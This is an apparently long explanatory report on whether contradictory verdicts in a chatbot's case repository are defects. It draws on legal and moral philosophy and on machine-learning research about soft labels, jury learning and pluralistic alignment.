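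A model told to follow the more authoritative or more recent verdict may fail to do so if it has to infer from the text how the verdicts are related. *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) tested models on US Supreme Court cases in which the later opinion explicitly overruled the earlier one. The models could use simple shortcuts, such as ruling out an earlier case overruling a later one, but they struggled with more open-ended questions about how cases were related. A repository that stores tiers, dates and overrulings as data can remove overruled verdicts before giving any cases to the model.

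Another safeguard is to check each precedent before using it. Yao and colleagues had a model decide every retrieved case again from its facts and replaced the recorded decision with the result. When they flipped a quarter of the stored decisions at random, the wrong labels shifted new decisions by about 18 points. In an analysis they hadn't planned, checking reduced the shift to about 6 points or less. On the measure they had chosen in advance, which also counted the checking model's mistakes, the four versions of the check removed 31–50% of the shift, short of the researchers' 70% goal.

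This worked as well as it did because the model had a written refund or claims policy to check against. Cases A and B have no such policy, so the model shouldn't replace the stored verdicts. It could still compare its own decisions with them and flag any case where they differ for a person to review before the chatbot relies on it.

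## Is inconsistency a defect? The moral and legal arguments

This report has so far treated contradictions as something to remove or work around. That makes sense if the judge who refused Case B was tired. It is less clearly right if two careful judges decided the cases, one answering Case A and the other refusing Case B, and both would do the same again. Deleting either verdict would then discard a considered opinion.

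Philosophers and legal theorists have long argued about whether a body of judgments should be consistent, but not always about the same situation. Sometimes one person holds two judgments that she can't follow together. At other times, several people disagree, though each is consistent, and one record contains their judgments. Marmor (2004), in *Should We Value Legislative Integrity?*, similarly distinguishes *internal* incoherence, within one moral outlook, from *external* incoherence, between the outlooks of different people.

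A repository can contain conflicting verdicts from a single expert or from different experts. An expert who gave conflicting verdicts in two cases has to change one or explain the difference, but if two experts decided the cases, neither has contradicted herself.

### Treating like cases alike

Suppose two people send a chatbot almost the same question on the same afternoon, and it answers the first but refuses the second. The second person can complain that the chatbot treated her worse for no reason. Her complaint is the same whether the inconsistency came from one confused judge or from two judges who sincerely disagreed.

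In *Foolish Consistency* (1996), Peters denies that equality explains complaints like hers. If answering was right, she should have received an answer even if nobody else had ever asked, and if refusing was right, answering her too would only add a second mistake. Peters concludes that consistency between court decisions matters only as a means to just decisions.

Following precedent can also multiply a mistake. Peters cites a comic poem by Sam Walter Foss in which a calf wanders home through a wood. A dog and then sheep follow its crooked trail, which becomes a lane, a road and finally a city street that people still follow centuries later.

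But this argument works best when one response is clearly right. On a close call, either response might be acceptable, so the second person can complain only about being treated differently. Peters partly answers this by defining justice so that it depends on the reasons for a decision as well as its outcome. If the chatbot refused her only because its search happened to return Case B first, it had no good reason to treat her differently.

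Predictability is a more practical argument for consistency, and Peters can accept it. In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), the US Supreme Court relied heavily on precedent to reaffirm the central part of its abortion rights decision, *Roe v. Wade*, although some justices in the majority had reservations about *Roe*. Peters defends the method of the three justices who wrote the lead opinion, regardless of the result, because they weighed the practical consequences of overruling *Roe*.

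Marmor agrees that people can't follow the law if it is too incoherent, but thinks this justifies only a minimum of coherence. Similarly, law needs some stability, but nobody concludes that it should change as little as possible. Besides, a repository can contain contradictions and still give users the predictable responses they need. If the panel's latest verdict always prevails, people can know what the chatbot will do even though older, conflicting verdicts remain on record.

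A repository can treat like cases alike and be predictable, yet still give poor verdicts. For example, a chatbot that refused every legal question would treat all users equally and predictably, but it would not help any of them.

### Checkerboard laws

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Law's Empire* (1986) that a political community should speak with one voice, meaning that it should act towards everyone according to a single coherent set of principles, as a person of principle would. He called this value *integrity*. *The Rise and Decline of Integrity* (Waldron, 2019) describes it as the law remaining true to its commitments even when they are arguably wrong or unjust.

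Dworkin's best-known argument for integrity uses an imaginary law. A country is divided over abortion, so its legislature permits abortion for women born on even days of the month and forbids it for women born on odd days. Each side gets about half of what it wants, yet almost everyone would find the law unacceptable. Dworkin called laws like this *checkerboard* laws and asked what is wrong with them. As Peters explains, he rejected three possible answers:

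- **The law produces injustice.** It also prevents some. People who don't know which side will win might prefer a law that is right for half of women to the risk of one that is wrong for all of them.
- **The law treats women unequally.** If we can rescue only some of a tyrant's prisoners, we should rescue them, even if luck decides which ones.
- **Legislators vote for something they think is unjust.** We would still object if a computer had produced the law from opinion polls and no legislator had voted for the compromise.

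Dworkin concluded that our objection must come from some further value, just as astronomers inferred Neptune's existence from the movements of other planets.

A repository built from crowd ratings is close to Dworkin's computer, because averaging the ratings can give two nearly identical requests opposite verdicts even though nobody decided to treat them differently.

Marmor thinks the abortion law is a bad example because we don't need integrity to explain what is wrong with it. A woman's birthday is no reason to permit or forbid her abortion, so the law makes a distinction without a good reason. Arbitrary lines are sometimes justified, as when an election needs some cut-off date for voters' ages, but abortion law doesn't need to divide women by birthday.

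Westmoreland also rejects the claim that only integrity condemns such laws. Peters says that what Dworkin calls integrity is really an aspect of justice. A government's inconsistency on a matter of principle shows that it is treating people unjustly.

If these critics are right, contradictory verdicts on nearly identical requests are still a defect, whether we call it a lack of integrity or a distinction without a reason. The repository should treat such requests alike unless someone finds a relevant difference between them.

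The dispute matters more for verdicts that don't formally contradict each other. Suppose the chatbot explains a dangerous climbing route to an adult because she has the right to risk her own life, but refuses to tell her about long fasts because it should protect her from herself. The two cases may share no factors, so the test for contradictions would find nothing. Dworkin would still object if no coherent set of principles could justify both verdicts.

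Peters also argues that even if legislatures owe us this kind of coherence, courts may not owe it to us. A judge can correct faults in the law within her reach, but she can't change what others have decided elsewhere. A legislature can revise the law as a whole.

The crowd worker who decides one case is in the sailor's position. The repository's maintainers are closer to a legislature, since they can search and change any entry. The worker can't be blamed for contradicting a verdict she never saw, but the maintainers have less excuse once they have a list of contradictions.

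### Revising judgments until they fit

The philosopher John Rawls described a method for dealing with conflicts among your own moral judgments. You compare your judgments about particular cases with your general principles, and revise either until they fit together. He called the result *reflective equilibrium*.

An expert who wants to answer A and refuse B could use this method. The conflict gives her a reason to revise something but doesn't determine what. She might decide that she gave the deadline too much weight and change her verdict on B, or she might find a principle that separates the two cases and keep both verdicts.

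The argument is much weaker if two different experts gave the verdicts. One expert may doubt her verdict when she hears the other's, especially if the other knows more about court deadlines. But both could reach reflective equilibrium and still disagree. No single person holds all the judgments in the repository, so if the maintainers revise them until they are consistent, the result will reflect the maintainers' own principles.

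A group can attempt something similar by talking. According to Caputo, the University of Washington team hopes that case-based reasoning will let people negotiate agreement on particular cases even where they can't agree on principles. To do that, people need to hear each other's reasons, which the crowd workers in the planned rating task don't do.

### Conflicts that leave something behind

Some philosophers think that a conflict between moral requirements isn't necessarily a sign of error, even within one person. Bernard Williams contrasted moral conflicts with conflicts between beliefs. If you discover that two of your beliefs can't both be true, you have a reason to give one up. But if you have two obligations and can meet only one, the other still stands even if you chose correctly. You may still owe someone an apology or an explanation, and philosophers call what is left over a *moral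 remainder*.

In Case X, the best response may be to answer, but the close deadline still matters. The chatbot could warn the asker that a mistake would be hard to repair and tell her where she can quickly check the answer with a person. It is more likely to do this if the repository keeps the reason for refusing as well as the verdict "answer". Williams's argument is therefore a good reason to record the outweighed considerations, but it doesn't require a second verdict to refuse.

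Ruth Barcan Marcus argued that even consistent principles can produce dilemmas. On her account, a set of rules is consistent if a person could obey all of them in at least one possible situation. Suppose you promise to meet one friend for lunch on Friday and to help another whenever she calls. You can usually keep both promises, but not if the second friend calls during lunch on Friday. The conflict doesn't show that you were wrong to make either promise.

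The pairs that van Woerkom calls an "inconsistency waiting to happen" have the same structure, because the two precedents are compatible until both apply to the same request. If Marcus is right, the maintainers shouldn't assume that one of the earlier verdicts was a mistake.

Her argument does less to excuse the contradiction between A and B, whose verdicts clashed before any new request arrived.

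Marcus also concluded that we should arrange things so that dilemmas occur less often. A repository can do this by offering judges more responses than "answer" and "refuse", as the planned crowd-rating task does. Judges who split over whether to answer or refuse Case X might all accept a general explanation of how to ask the court for more time.

### Reasonable disagreement

In later work, Rawls argued that people in a free society will reach different moral and religious views even if they reason carefully and in good faith. He called this *reasonable pluralism*. Marmor uses the idea against Dworkin, arguing that a fully coherent body of law would have to follow a single moral outlook, and everyone who reasonably held a different one would lose out.

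Marmor doesn't regret the usual causes of incoherent law. Legislatures give some powers to specialised agencies, whose aims may conflict. Political parties compromise, and new governments leave many of their predecessors' laws in place, partly out of respect for the voters who have just lost. A repository could become incoherent for similar reasons if it had separate panels of doctors and lawyers, or if a new panel inherited the verdicts of an old one.

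One possible reply is that a community's single voice could include respect for other people's views. Marmor thinks this only renames the problem, because respect for other views would still limit how far the law could follow any one of them.

This is a strong argument against making every verdict fit one moral theory, but it doesn't justify keeping both A and B in force. Marmor points out that a set of rules can be incoherent without containing a contradiction. In the patchwork, cautious doctors might decide questions about medication while bolder lawyers decide questions about court forms. Perhaps nobody would have designed the system that way, but two people asking the same question about a court form would still get the same response. If they got opposite responses for no reason, Marmor's own objection to the checkerboard law would apply.

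A chatbot can't stay neutral just because reasonable people disagree. Marmor notes that a legal decision not to intervene in a dispute is still a judgment. Refusing to help someone with a court deadline is also a choice, and the person may miss the deadline because of it.

People can accept a common rule without giving up their objections to it. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) describes law as a set of general rules that bind everyone's daily conduct despite fundamental disagreements about how to live. The people who think the chatbot should refuse Case X can accept a decision to answer it and still argue for changing that decision.

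### Agreeing about cases without agreeing on theory

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks people can often agree on what to do in a particular case, and on a modest reason for it, without agreeing on any deeper theory. He calls this an *incompletely theorised agreement*. For example, a chatbot's judges might all agree that it should treat minors more cautiously than adults, even if some want to protect children from harm and others want to protect parents' authority.

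This suits a repository whose judges have different moral outlooks, but it gives no reason to keep contradictions. If the judges disagree about whether to answer Case X, they have no agreement on that case to preserve. Sunstein also gives consistency an important role. Caputo reports that, for Sunstein, the only test of truth in law may be our considered judgments about cases once we have made them cohere.

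Caputo compares two ways of shaping an AI system's behaviour to the legal theories of Dworkin and Sunstein. Constitutional AI, developed by Anthropic, trains a model to follow a written list of principles. Caputo likens this to Dworkin's ideal judge, who first looks for interpretations that fit the existing law and then chooses the one that shows it in the best moral light. Case repositories are closer to Sunstein's approach, because people start with particular cases and build up from them.

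Caputo argues that principles and cases each have a weakness that the other can help repair. A principle such as "do what is good for humanity" is so vague that the model has to supply most of its meaning, in ways the developers may not be able to predict. Cases are more specific, but a repository needs a way to decide which similarities between them matter. The University of Washington team leaves that choice to experts, and Caputo objects that this excludes other people's views.

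Caputo therefore proposes combining principles with cases. Members of the public would choose principles, a language model would write cases that test them, and people would decide those cases and explain their decisions. If people who had chosen different principles picked the same response, the developers would have found an incompletely theorised agreement.

The proposal also includes higher-level principles for settling conflicts. Caputo draws on Dworkin's view that judges should usually respect majority opinion, but less so when basic rights are at stake. Caputo worries about majority rule partly because of an Anthropic experiment in which 1,000 members of the public helped choose 75 principles. Where two groups disagreed strongly, the majority won, and the final list left out the minority's values.

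This would resolve some contradictions, and Caputo thinks public discussion of disagreements could itself help models learn how to decide. But the judges may never agree on Case X. The majority would then normally prevail, though it might have to give way if the case involves a basic right, and someone has to decide whether it does. Marmor's objection to Dworkin applies here too, since reasonable people may rank the higher-level principles differently. Caputo, who now works with the University of Washington team, says experiments are still needed to find out which of these ideas improve alignment.

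Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, calls Caputo's account and several others valuable but claims to offer a more comprehensive one with more concrete guidance. Boeglin starts instead from existing law and would have AI systems learn from the answers it already gives, such as the duties an agent owes to the person she represents. This would help the chatbot decide whose interests to put first, but it would help less if both responses to Case X were lawful and the judges disagreed about which was better.

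### Recording minority opinions

Legal traditions can keep disagreement on record without making both sides binding. Eduyot, a tractate of the Mishnah, the collection of Jewish law from around the year 200, explains why a single person's opinion is recorded when the law follows the majority. One reason is that a later court may prefer the minority opinion and rely on it. Rabbi Judah gives nearly the opposite reason, that if someone later cites the rejected view as tradition, people can tell him it was only one person's opinion.

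Both reasons apply to a repository. Suppose the panel votes 12 to 8 to answer Case X. The entry can give "answer" as the binding verdict and include the eight members' reasons for refusing. If the chatbot later gives several people bad advice close to their deadlines, a new panel can start from those reasons. If nothing has changed, the record shows that the original panel already considered those reasons.

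Judicial dissents work similarly. In *Casey*, Chief Justice Rehnquist wrote that the Court had decided *Roe* wrongly and should overrule it. A majority did so in 2022 in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, and three justices dissented. Recording dissents is defensible because courts make mistakes, and a recorded dissent makes it easier to reopen a question. This is a better defence than assuming that dissenters are ahead of their time, because whether a later court's return to a minority view is progress depends on which side you think was right.

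Writing dissents suits disagreements between people. When a single judge has both answered and refused the same request, neither verdict is a dissent, and she should say which one she now stands by. Dissents also don't support leaving A and B equally binding, because a court that splits five to four still gives the parties one result.

### Does preserving disagreement shelter prejudice?

Suppose some workers refuse to answer when two men ask a chatbot about their rights as tenants, but answer when a man and a woman ask the same question. Other workers answer in both cases. If the repository records this as reasonable disagreement, it presents a prejudice as a legitimate minority view. A later panel could rely on that view, and a model trained on the verdicts could learn the prejudice.

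People who want to preserve disagreement can reply that they never meant to include verdicts like these. Marmor says that not every fundamental moral principle is open to reasonable disagreement. Dworkin holds that basic rights limit majority opinion, and those rights would protect the two men even if most workers wanted to refuse them.

People also disagree about where reasonable disagreement ends. Marmor (2004) gives the example of same-sex marriage, which its supporters saw as a matter of basic rights, while its opponents might see it as a matter of tradition that should stay out of constitutional debate. Anyone building a repository that recorded disagreement about everything except basic rights would have had to settle whether same-sex marriage was a basic right before deciding whether to record disagreement about it.

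The maintainers can catch some prejudice without settling it by showing each worker both versions of the tenancy question. A worker who refuses only the two men must either contradict herself or claim that the couple's sex is a reason to refuse, which a second group can then openly reject. The check fails if each worker sees only one version. It also can't catch someone who refuses all tenancy questions because she thinks most people who ask them are gay.

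Removing contradictions can also preserve prejudice. If most workers refuse the two men, a repair that changes as few verdicts as possible will delete the fair ones. In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), the Supreme Court upheld compulsory racial segregation, and only Justice Harlan dissented. Segregation remained lawful until *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1954. Following *Plessy* consistently would have prolonged the injustice, and Harlan's dissent kept the argument against segregation on record.

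Appealing to general principles doesn't guarantee a sound verdict either. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), Justice Holmes defended forced sterilisation largely on grounds of public welfare. Caputo reports Sunstein's criticism that Holmes reasoned from a very general principle without testing it against more modest ones that could explain the earlier cases. A repository needs people who can challenge the reasons for any verdict, whether majority or minority.

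### When the chatbot has to choose one response

The asker in Case X will get one response, however many opinions the repository keeps. If 60% of the judges would answer and 40% would refuse, the chatbot could answer a randomly chosen 60% of such requests. Over many requests, each group of judges would get its preferred outcome in proportion to its size.

But this would be a checkerboard law that sorts people by a random number instead of a birthday. In Dworkin's prisoner example, luck is acceptable because we can't rescue everyone. A chatbot can give all of these askers the same response, so it doesn't need luck to decide who gets which answer. The developer may still create a lottery by accident, because language models usually generate text with some randomness.

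Different responses are easier to justify when users choose the values behind them. Caputo asks whether people should be able to set the values of the AI systems they use in their own lives. One user might want direct legal information and accept the risk, while another might want the chatbot to send her to a lawyer. If they then get different responses to Case X, each can recognise the reason for the difference.

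This works best when the person who chooses also bears the risk. In a custody dispute, bad advice to a parent could harm the child, who did not choose the settings, so the panel would have to decide what the chatbot may say, whatever the parent prefers.

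## Training models to represent disagreement

When developers train a model on only the majority verdict for each case, the model can show no sign of the minority's reasons, even if the repository records them. Suppose 60 of 100 careful judges would answer Case X and 40 would refuse. The training data then contains only the label "answer", just as it would if all 100 had agreed.

### Majority labels and soft labels

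A model that predicts verdicts gives each one a probability, and training adjusts the model to lower a penalty, usually *cross-entropy*. If q is the model's probability for "answer" and p is the share of judges who chose it, the penalty is

L(q) = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q).

Let p be the label's probability for the majority answer and q the model's. With a majority label, p is 1, so the penalty keeps falling as q approaches 100%. A *soft label* stores the verdict as a distribution over answers, so here p is 0.6. The slope of the penalty is then −0.6/q + 0.4/(1 − q), which is zero at q = 0.6, where the penalty is lowest.

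| Model's probability for "answer" | Penalty with the majority label | Penalty with the 60–40 soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 60% | 0.511 | 0.673 |
| 90% | 0.105 | 0.984 |
| 99% | 0.010 | 1.848 |

Training on the 100 verdicts one at a time has the same effect, because their penalties add up to 100 times the soft-label penalty. Contradictory cases can therefore act as an accidental soft label. If six of ten near-copies have the verdict "answer" and the model treats all ten as identical, its penalty is lowest when it gives "answer" a probability of 60%. Deleting the four refusals would make the repository consistent but push the model towards certainty. A large model might also memorise incidental details of each near-copy and so learn distinctions that the judges did not make.

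Soft labels need a fair number of judges. If 60% of all suitable judges would answer a case and the rest would refuse, there is still a 32% chance that most of a random five would refuse. *Can Large Language Models Capture Dissenting Human Voices?* (2023) describes a project that collected 100 labels per item for existing language datasets. The new majority label differed from the original on 22% of the items.

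### What a distribution leaves out

If ten lawyers would always refuse Case X and ten other people would always answer it, the soft label is 50–50. It is also 50–50 if all 20 judges are undecided, and training rewards the same prediction either way. The repeat test described earlier can distinguish these situations, but only if the repository recorded who gave each verdict.

The label would look the same again if half the judges had merely assumed a custody dispute, so the repository needs their reasons too.

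Averaging the verdicts on each case also hides how verdicts on different cases are correlated. Suppose two cases each split the judges evenly. The judges may divide into the same two groups both times, so that a judge's verdict on one case perfectly predicts her verdict on the other, or the two splits may be unrelated. The soft labels are the same either way.

### Models of individual judges

A judge-level model receives a case and the judge's identity or some of her earlier verdicts, and predicts what she would decide. Developers can also average its predictions over all the judges to get a soft label, which gives a probability for each possible verdict.

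Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, report on a competition in which 15 teams predicted distributions, individual labels or both. The four datasets covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and inference (the data on whether one text follows from another that Weber-Genzel and colleagues had collected). None contained moral verdicts. For individual labels, the best system on each dataset compares with a simple baseline like this:

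| Dataset | Judges | Average labels per judge | Error of the best system | Error of always guessing the commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, rated 1 to 6 | 872 | 37 | 15.6% | 23.9% |
| Irony, yes or no | 506 | 186 | 28.9% | 31.6% |
| Paraphrase, rated −5 to 5 | 4 | 500 | 8.0% | 36.2% |
| Inference, three labels | 4 | 483 | 12.4% | 34.5% |

(For the two rating scales, the error is the average distance from the judge's rating, as a share of the scale's length.)

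On the irony data, only the winning team did significantly better than the baseline. Leonardelli and colleagues suspect that the large number of judges made the task hard, but the sarcasm data had more judges, who each gave fewer labels, and systems beat the baseline by a wider margin there. The irony data also covered nine languages.

The two datasets with four judges included a written explanation for every label, and the leading systems used these explanations. That supports collecting reasons in a case repository. But the results may overstate how well the systems would perform on new cases, which won't come with explanations. If a system's lead depended on reading a judge's explanation of the item it had to predict, it would lose that lead on new cases.

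The overall winner fine-tuned a language model and included as many of the judge's earlier labels in its prompt as would fit. Those examples produced large gains, but demographic information made almost no difference. The top three teams all predicted individual labels, then combined them into distributions.

The organisers scored predicted distributions by their distance from the human one, because cross-entropy makes a model look worse on divided items even when it is exactly right. A perfect prediction of a 60–40 split still has a penalty of 0.673, as the first table shows. On irony, the best system missed the observed share by about 21 percentage points on average, against 26 for the baseline. Much of that 21-point error is unavoidable because most irony items had around five judges. Even a perfect forecast of an evenly divided population misses the share among five randomly chosen members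 by 19 points on average.

Every judge in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition gives no evidence about how well such systems predict the judgments of new people. This matters for a repository whose operators keep hiring new workers.

### Choosing a jury openly

Even when a model can predict each judge's decision, someone has to choose which judges count. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) makes that choice explicit by having the user allot jury seats to people with stated characteristics. The software fills the seats with randomly chosen matching people from those who labelled the training data, predicts each one's decision on the new item, and averages the predictions. It repeats this with many juries and reports the median of the averages.

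The jury's composition can determine whether the chatbot answers. Suppose 80% of lawyers would refuse Case X, but only 30% of people who have gone without a lawyer because of the cost would. A jury of eight lawyers and four people from the second group would average 63% in favor of refusing. With four lawyers and eight people from the second group, the average would fall to 47%, and the chatbot would answer.

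Majority voting also depends on who votes, which is whoever happened to sign up as a crowd worker. With a jury, critics can see who was chosen and dispute the choice. But a developer could try several juries and keep the one with the most convenient result, making its own preference look legitimate. A repository should therefore fix the jury's composition for each type of case before anyone sees the predictions. The jurors are also only predictions, made separately, so they cannot change each other's minds.

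### Three aims for a model

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three things developers might want from a model when people disagree:

- **Overton pluralism:** the response presents all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that a society treats as acceptable.
- **Steerable pluralism:** the model can respond from a particular viewpoint on request. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalisation as a form of this.
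- **Distributional pluralism:** over many responses, the model gives each answer about as often as a chosen population would.

Presenting the range of reasonable answers suits advice. Someone deciding whether to represent herself in court can use the reasons on both sides. But if developers set the range too wide, the model creates false balance by giving a fringe view equal space. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if large parts of the population would agree with it, though the second test could let in a popular prejudice.

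Presenting every view doesn't help when the system has to choose one action, since the chatbot can't both give the asker in Case X the information and withhold it. Matching the population's distribution of views would decide her request by lottery, an approach rejected in the previous section. Steering the model toward one viewpoint fits such decisions best, provided that the viewpoint comes from the panel's binding verdict or from a jury chosen in advance.

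A predicted distribution is still useful internally. A forecast that judges would split 60–40 on a new case, rather than 98–2, is a good reason to send the case to the panel.

Ordinary training may already favour the first aim over the third. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2025) examines why models give less varied responses after alignment training. Much of the apparent loss of variety came from removing unhelpful content and from longer responses that combined information from several of the original model's responses.

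### Do models reproduce moral disagreement?

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test to a case repository. The researchers collected 1,618 dilemmas from r/AmITheAsshole with 51,776 user judgments, about 32 per dilemma. They rewrote the dilemmas to remove the forum's style, then asked each model for as many verdicts on each dilemma as people had given. The gap is the difference between the share of people and the share of model responses that called the behaviour acceptable.

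GPT models had an average gap of about 25 percentage points. A "council" that drew its verdicts from several companies' models had a gap of 22 points. Where people were almost evenly divided, the gaps grew to about 34 points for the GPT models and about 30 for the council, because the models often gave the same verdict nearly every time.

On average, the GPT models did no better than you would by guessing "50%" for every dilemma without reading any of them. In the first version of the study, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) report almost equal numbers of dilemmas in each of five bands of agreement, from 50–60% up to 90–100%, so that guess would be off by about 25 points on average, the same as the GPT models. On the most divided band, 50–60%, it would never be off by more than 10 points.

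With GPT models, telling the model to respond as a Reddit user of a certain age and gender worked no better than plain prompting. Giving the model values to reason from worked much better. Russo and colleagues sorted the values in people's written reasons into 60 types, such as autonomy and honesty, and estimated how often each came up for each topic. For each verdict, they drew a random set of values at those frequencies and asked the model to judge the dilemma using those values. The average gap fell from 22 points to 8, and on 300 new dilemmas it fell from 24 to 11.

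The 11-point gap is probably the better guide. The reported gap fell to 5 points for the most divided dilemmas in the main set. That is hard to explain, because even a model whose true rate exactly matched the human share would miss it by about 7 points on average if it gave only 32 verdicts. All the judgments also come from one English-speaking forum, so the method reproduces that community's disagreements.

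Repeated questioning may understate how well models can predict disagreement. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared it with asking a model what percentage of people would choose a label. The paper tested 60 combinations of model size, prompt and type of reasoning on five datasets about hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot responses. On items where people were closely divided, asking for a percentage gave the more accurate distribution in 98% of comparisons.

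Asking ordinary chat models to think step by step usually improved their forecasts on the divided items, but models trained to reason on problems with one checkable answer, such as mathematics, did worse than their ordinary counterparts in 82% of comparisons. In a sample of 40 items where a reasoning model and its ordinary counterpart gave different forecasts, the reasoning model mostly assumed that everyone would apply the labelling instructions the same way, while the ordinary model considered people's different backgrounds.

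Ni and colleagues also trained two small models on thousands of items with the real human splits. On the divided items, one of them was off from the human share by 9 to 15 points on four datasets, while the best prompted model for each was off by 16 to 18. On hate speech, however, the small model was off by 25 points and the best prompted model by 17. All these items had a minority of between a third and a half, so a blind guess of 50% is never more than 17 points off. Here too, every prompting method did worse than the blind guess when averaged across model sizes.

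All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may represent disagreement better. Higher accuracy on ordinary tests wouldn't show this, because those tests count the majority's label as correct. If people split 60–40 on an item and a model gives the majority's label with 100% confidence, the usual measure treats that confidence as perfect, even though the model failed to predict that 40% of people would choose a different label.

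### How many views fit into one response?

Measuring Overton pluralism requires finding out which views exist and whether the people who hold them feel represented. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,208 people in the United States on 60 questions about politics and values. For each of three questions, participants wrote their own view, voted on other participants' statements, and rated from 1 to 5 how well responses by eight models represented them. The researchers grouped people who voted alike and counted a group's view as covered if the group gave the model's response an average rating of at least 4. A model's score is the share of views it covers, averaged over the questions.

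The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.42. Counting a view as covered if any of the eight models covered it would raise the score to only 0.69.

A weighted version counts each view by the number of people who hold it. On gun control, the researchers found six views. A response that covered only the most common view, held by 61% of participants, and another held by 5% would have an unweighted score of 2/6, or 0.33, and a weighted score of 0.66. A repository meant to protect minority opinions should use the unweighted score, because covering the majority view doesn't raise it much.

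The scores are less precise than they seem. Each question had about 60 participants and an average of seven to ten groups, so whether a model "covers" a view can depend on a few people's ratings. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also found that models with higher coverage scores tended to seem more politically slanted (a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and neutrality), and they suggest a possible trade-off between the two. With only seven models, a correlation this strong would appear by chance more than a third of the time.

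Someone also has to decide whose views define the window. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that benchmarks record which people judged a view reasonable. If a repository kept the same kind of record, its users could see whether, for example, only lawyers had decided which responses to Case X were acceptable.

Elaborate methods don't always help. *VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025) found that on health questions, simple prompting consistently covered more values than Modular Pluralism, which adds separate modules for different communities. Russo and colleagues combined several of their value sets into one written response and showed it to 100 people next to an ordinary response. Participants rated the combined response as clearly more pluralistic, but preferred it only 51.6% of the time.

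### Thin records, stereotypes and unequal treatment

A crowd worker may judge only a few cases, too few to show how she differs from everyone else. One remedy is to start from the average judge and move towards the individual as her record grows:

estimate = (cases she answered + 10 × average rate) ÷ (cases she judged + 10)

A judge's rate of answering can be estimated by combining her own verdicts with the average for all judges, counted as if it were 10 more verdicts. If judges answer 60% of cases on average and she has answered one of four, the estimate is 50%. If she has answered 10 of 40, it is 32%. Counting the average as more than 10 verdicts would mean it takes more evidence to outweigh it. This estimates only her general leniency, and learning that she is strict about deadlines but relaxed about money would take many more verdicts. A repository that wants to model people individually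 would therefore do better to get 100 verdicts each from 50 people than five each from 1,000, though it would cover a narrower range of people.

Developers could fill the gaps with demographic information, but the model may then treat a person as a typical member of her group. Poole-Dayan and colleagues cite earlier work in which asking models to speak for particular populations led to harmful stereotypes. In the disagreement competition, one team found that nationality and ethnicity improved a smaller model's predictions. But the winning team got nearly all its benefit from people's past labels, so the risk of stereotyping is hard to justify where such labels exist. Juries need care for the same reason. Gordon and colleagues allot seats by characteristics but fill them with models of individual people, so two jurors from the same group can disagree.

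Steerable models may also adjust to users who never asked them to. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* reports that models covered fewer viewpoints after a user revealed her own belief. Two people who ask the same question could then get different ranges of opinion, each weighted toward what that person already believed.

A repository's maintainers can test whether an asker's stated opinion affects the chatbot's decision to answer or refuse by sending it pairs of messages that differ only in that opinion. If the opinion is irrelevant to the verdict, the chatbot should answer both messages or refuse both.
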